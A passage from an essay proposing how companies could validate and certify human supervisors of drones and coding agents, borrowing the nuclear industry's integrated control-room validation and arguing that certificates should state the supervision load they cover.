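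The argument works best for tasks that someone can specify beforehand, such as hitting a mapped building. According to the article, people still had to identify targets in changing situations because the computer vision of 2019 was too unreliable. Vision systems have improved since, but companies employ supervisors for the cases that nobody specified. The choice of supervisor matters as long as a person must handle those cases.

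### Validating the crew and the control room together

After Three Mile Island, nuclear regulators put more emphasis on testing both operators and control rooms. The NRC examines each operator, and it also expects the designer of a new control room to carry out "integrated system validation". Crews who resemble the plant's future staff, and who did not help design the room, work through normal operations, failures and accidents in a full simulator with the real procedures. The designer sets the criteria for success beforehand. If crews fail to meet them, the designer must find and fix the cause, which may be the display, the procedure, the staffing or the training.

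A company with drones or coding agents could do this before it certifies anyone, by putting 15 trained supervisors through the same scenarios with the planned number of systems. If nearly all of them miss a failure, the arrangement is at fault, but if only three miss it, the company has reason to look at those three. Nuclear validations often use even fewer crews. Fifteen people are too few to establish a precise catch rate, but they are enough to reveal a job that almost nobody can do.

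The nuclear model is harder to follow when the software changes every month. Repeating the whole exercise each time would be impractical, so the company would have to reserve it for changes large enough to require a full retest of supervisors, and rely on in-service checks in between. If every supervisor's catch rate falls in the same month, the company should look for a problem with the arrangement before blaming individual supervisors.

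Individual tests are still useful after the arrangement has been validated. The 15 people in the trial showed that supervisors like them can do the job, but the company still has to make sure that the people it hires next year are like them. People can differ a lot on the same task, as the beginners and advanced programmers did in the experiment with coding agents. A test can also show what kind of practice each person needs.

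The certificate can also protect the supervisor if it states the arrangement it covers and the employer signs that part. If a company certifies someone to watch 20 drones and gives them 40 on the night of an accident, the document shows that the company broke its own limit. Without it, the supervisor would have only their word that 40 was too many.
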